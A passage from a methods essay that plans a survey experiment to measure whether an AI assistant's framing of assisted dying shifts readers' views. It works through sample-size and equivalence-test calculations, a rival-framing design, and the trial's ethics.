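An auditor testing a particular assistant would add its usual division as a sixth group. The distance between the supporters' and opponents' groups shows how far the choice of parts can shift people's conclusions, and the sixth group shows where this assistant falls in that range. Because the auditor compares the two sides' divisions, they also don't have to decide which undivided answer is fair.

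The no-answer group is necessary because even an answer that takes no side can move people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a trial in which 616 people gave an opinion on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, a voice assistant that took no side moved people who started at the midpoint 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Without the control group, the researchers might have treated this assistant as a neutral baseline and missed the shift.

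Ideally, every answer would have the same length and the same facts. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) came close to this in a small experiment, using chatbots that gave the same facts and differed only in whether they emphasised pacifist or fiscally conservative values. An auditor testing answers about assisted dying could collect a dozen findings and arrange all of them under each side's headings.

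This will not work perfectly, because no factual finding can settle whether a doctor may ever kill. Using the same facts for every division also removes any effect of which facts the assistant looks up, so the auditor should run a second version in which each division has its own facts. If the two sides' divisions lead people to conclusions 1 point apart with shared facts and 5 points apart with their own, most of the 5-point gap comes from the choice of facts.

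### What to measure

The most important measure is people's position on legalisation, both on a scale from 0 to 100 and as a yes or no. The auditor would also ask about their factual beliefs, such as how often safeguards fail, and how important they think each consideration is. After reading the answer, people would say whether they approve of it. A month later, they would answer the questions about position, beliefs and importance again.

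Asking people for their position beforehand makes the estimates more precise, but might lead them to repeat that answer afterwards. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no such bias in six studies. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticises those studies for relying on convenience samples of fairly practised survey takers. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, then repeated the comparison on a larger scale. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* reports results from 13,163 people and reaches the general conclusion stated in its title.

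Questions about importance are riskier to ask beforehand. A list of twelve considerations from both sides is itself a division of the question, and someone who has just rated "doctors must not kill" is unlikely to overlook it when an answer leaves it out. Only a random half of participants should rate importance before reading the answers. If the answers affect that half less, the questionnaire has probably counteracted the assistant's division of the question.

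More participants also drop out of longer questionnaires, and *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the promised gain in precision assumes the sample does not shrink. Online trials now also have to exclude AI agents. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) did this by adding an optional coding task that few people attempt and excluding anyone who finished it in under 7 seconds.

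### How many people the trial needs

The required sample depends on how much people's answers vary. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 people, attitudes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 25.5 before treatment. If positions before and after have a correlation of 0.7, which is an assumption, knowing someone's earlier position reduces the unexplained variation to

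25.5 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 18.

This is probably cautious. In *The AI's Poker Face*, changes in individual opinions had standard deviations equivalent to 9 to 18 points on a 100-point scale.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if an effect of a given size exists, 80% of such trials would detect it. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups requires

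n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / 2² ≈ 1,270 people in each group.

Without the earlier measurement, the standard deviation would be 25.5 and each group would need about 2,550 people. For a yes-or-no answer with support near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

Five groups of 1,570 total 7,850 people, about the size of Stray and colleagues' study and a tenth the size of Hackenburg's. Testing three comparisons instead of one, and correcting for the added risk of a false positive, would raise the 1,270 figure to about 1,700.

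If only 40% of a 2-point shift remains after a month, the follow-up has to detect a difference of 0.8 points, which takes nearly 8,000 people in each group. A trial of ordinary size could therefore measure the persistence of large shifts but not of small ones. The auditor should also analyze everyone who returns in their original group, as *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) did, because dropping people who skimmed the answer would make the groups less comparable.

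### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A trial with 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 18 would miss a true 2-point shift nearly nine times in ten. A developer who runs such a trial and finds no significant difference between a divided answer and an undivided one therefore can't conclude that dividing the question is neutral. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of studies that try to confirm earlier findings of no effect, because researchers can almost always get a non-significant result if their samples are small enough.

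Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the answers differ enough to matter. The auditor decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as anything under 2 points in either direction. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least 2 points in favour of legalisation and that it is at least 2 points against. The auditor can call the answers equivalent only after rejecting both, which means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −2 and 2.

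Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the sample size. With the same assumptions as before, it is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 18² / 2² ≈ 1,390 people in each group.

This gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero. If the true difference is 1 point, the trial needs about 4,000 people in each group, because it has to distinguish a difference of 1 point from a difference of 2.

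Lakens describes four possible results when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Estimated difference | People per group | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,390 | −0.8 to 1.4 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 3.0 | 1,390 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 1.7 to 4.3 | The division moves people |
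| 1.2 | 1,390 | 0.1 to 2.3 | −0.1 to 2.5 | The trial cannot tell |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.7 | The division moves people, but too little to matter |

The differences of 0.3 and 1.2 are both non-significant, but only the smaller one supports a claim of neutrality.

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends basing limits like the 2-point one on the consequences of acting on the result, and stating them openly with reasons. Two points is close to the shift that Potter and her colleagues found after conversations about presidential candidates. A campaigner in a close referendum might want a limit of 1 point, which would quadruple the sample to about 5,550 people in each group. People on both sides should agree to the limit before anyone sees the data.

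The average could still be near zero if supporters and opponents shifted in opposite directions. The auditor would need about 1,390 supporters and 1,390 opponents in every group to rule this out.

### Showing people the rival division

An informative answer should change some minds, so the auditor needs to distinguish learning from steering. A change of mind is learning if people keep it after seeing what the answer left out, and steering if it depends on their not seeing it.

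One way to audit a division is to show people the rival division afterwards. Half the participants would read the supporters' division, give their position, then read the opponents' division and give their position again. The other half would read them in the opposite order. Political scientists already use designs that give each person two opposing treatments in turn. Any lingering effect of the first treatment is a nuisance in those designs, but here the auditor wants to measure it.

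Suppose people start at an average of 54 out of 100. The table shows three patterns that might follow.

| Supporters' division first | Then opponents' | Opponents' division first | Then supporters' | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | 50 | 58 | People learned something from the supporters' division that the rival did not outweigh |
| 58 | 54 | 50 | 54 | Each division moved people because of what it left out |
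| 58 | 57 | 50 | 51 | People largely kept the conclusion they reached first |

The last pattern is the most worrying. By the end everyone has read the same material, yet the two halves are 6 points apart, so the difference must come from the order in which they read it. Offering the rival division only on request would not fix this, since even people who asked for it would mostly keep their first conclusion.

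The middle pattern is more hopeful because showing both divisions removes the difference. It also suggests that an assistant showing only one division steers people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Objections to the rival-division test

People may keep their first conclusion because they want to seem consistent, not because of what they learned. An auditor can check this by having some people read both divisions before giving any position. If their conclusions don't depend on which division they read first, the wish to seem consistent probably explains the earlier difference.

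The opposite problem is that people may be swayed most by whatever they read last. If a reader moves from 54 to 58, then returns to 54 after reading the opponents' division, the move to 58 might have been right and the opponents' division misleading. The follow-up a month later helps, since the effect of reading something last should fade. But no trial can show which division deserved more influence, because that depends partly on values.

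A deeper objection is that the test compares only two divisions. A third set of subquestions, perhaps about grieving relatives, might change people's minds again. So the test can show that a conclusion survives one serious challenge, but not every challenge. The choice of rival division also matters, because almost any conclusion would survive a weak one. Using the lists from committed people makes it harder to pick a weak rival.

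Finally, the distinction between learning and steering assumes that people should consider everything relevant. Someone who believes that doctors must never kill may regard the supporters' division of the question as a distraction. If that person changes their mind after reading both sides' divisions, the auditor would count the change as learning, but the person might later call it a lapse. At the end, the auditor could show people which subquestions each answer included and left out, then ask whether they endorse how they reached their conclusion.

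Auditors can partly distinguish learning from steering by measuring what people believe and what they consider important. If people change their position as their beliefs about safeguards become more accurate, they seem to have learned something. If their position changes because they now consider safeguards more important, while their beliefs stay the same, the division may have steered them, although reading it may also have helped them realise what they care about.

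### The ethics of the trial

The trial deliberately gives some people a selective answer about assisted dying. Each answer would be accurate and similar to what an assistant might say anyway, so the risk to most participants is small. It is larger for people who are seriously ill or caring for someone who is, and the auditor should warn people about the topic and let them leave at any point. Running the trial just before a referendum on assisted dying would be hard to justify, because thousands of voters would have read one-sided findings.

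Telling people exactly what the trial tests would probably change how they read. The consent form could instead say that they may see an incomplete answer and will receive a fuller one later. An ethics board should review the plan, as one did for Princeton's audit of ChatGPT. Participants in that audit read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. Similar protection would be important for anyone who has discussed an illness with an assistant.

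Showing participants the opponents' division is a good way to give them the fuller answer, but if they see it immediately, the follow-up can't measure how long the effect of the supporters' division lasts on its own. The auditor could show it to half the participants immediately and to the rest after a month. The second group would then spend a month with a selective answer, which seems acceptable for a shift of a few points but not for people about to make a medical decision.

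### Comparing remedies

The same design can test ways to reduce a division's influence. One is to include evaluative subquestions in the answer, as the design already does for one group. Others are to ask what the user cares about before reporting evidence, to state which considerations the answer omits, or to offer a menu of both sides' divisions. Stray and colleagues' balanced response would be a good choice for the undivided answer.

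Warnings are another option. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested warnings that an AI model might be biased, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. Both warnings made the AI less persuasive. But a warning could do this by making people distrust everything the assistant says, including accurate figures on safeguards, so the auditor should check that people still learn the facts.

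A remedy works if people who read one side's division reach conclusions closer to those of people who read the other's, without their factual beliefs becoming less accurate. Testing this takes four groups, one for each side's division with the remedy and one for each without it. Showing that a remedy cuts a 4-point gap to 2 points would take about 2,540 people per group, or roughly 10,000 in all. Testing five remedies this way would be expensive, so it makes sense to try them first in the text audit and drop any that don't improve coverage. Warnings can't be screened this way because they don't change coverage, so they have to be tested with users.
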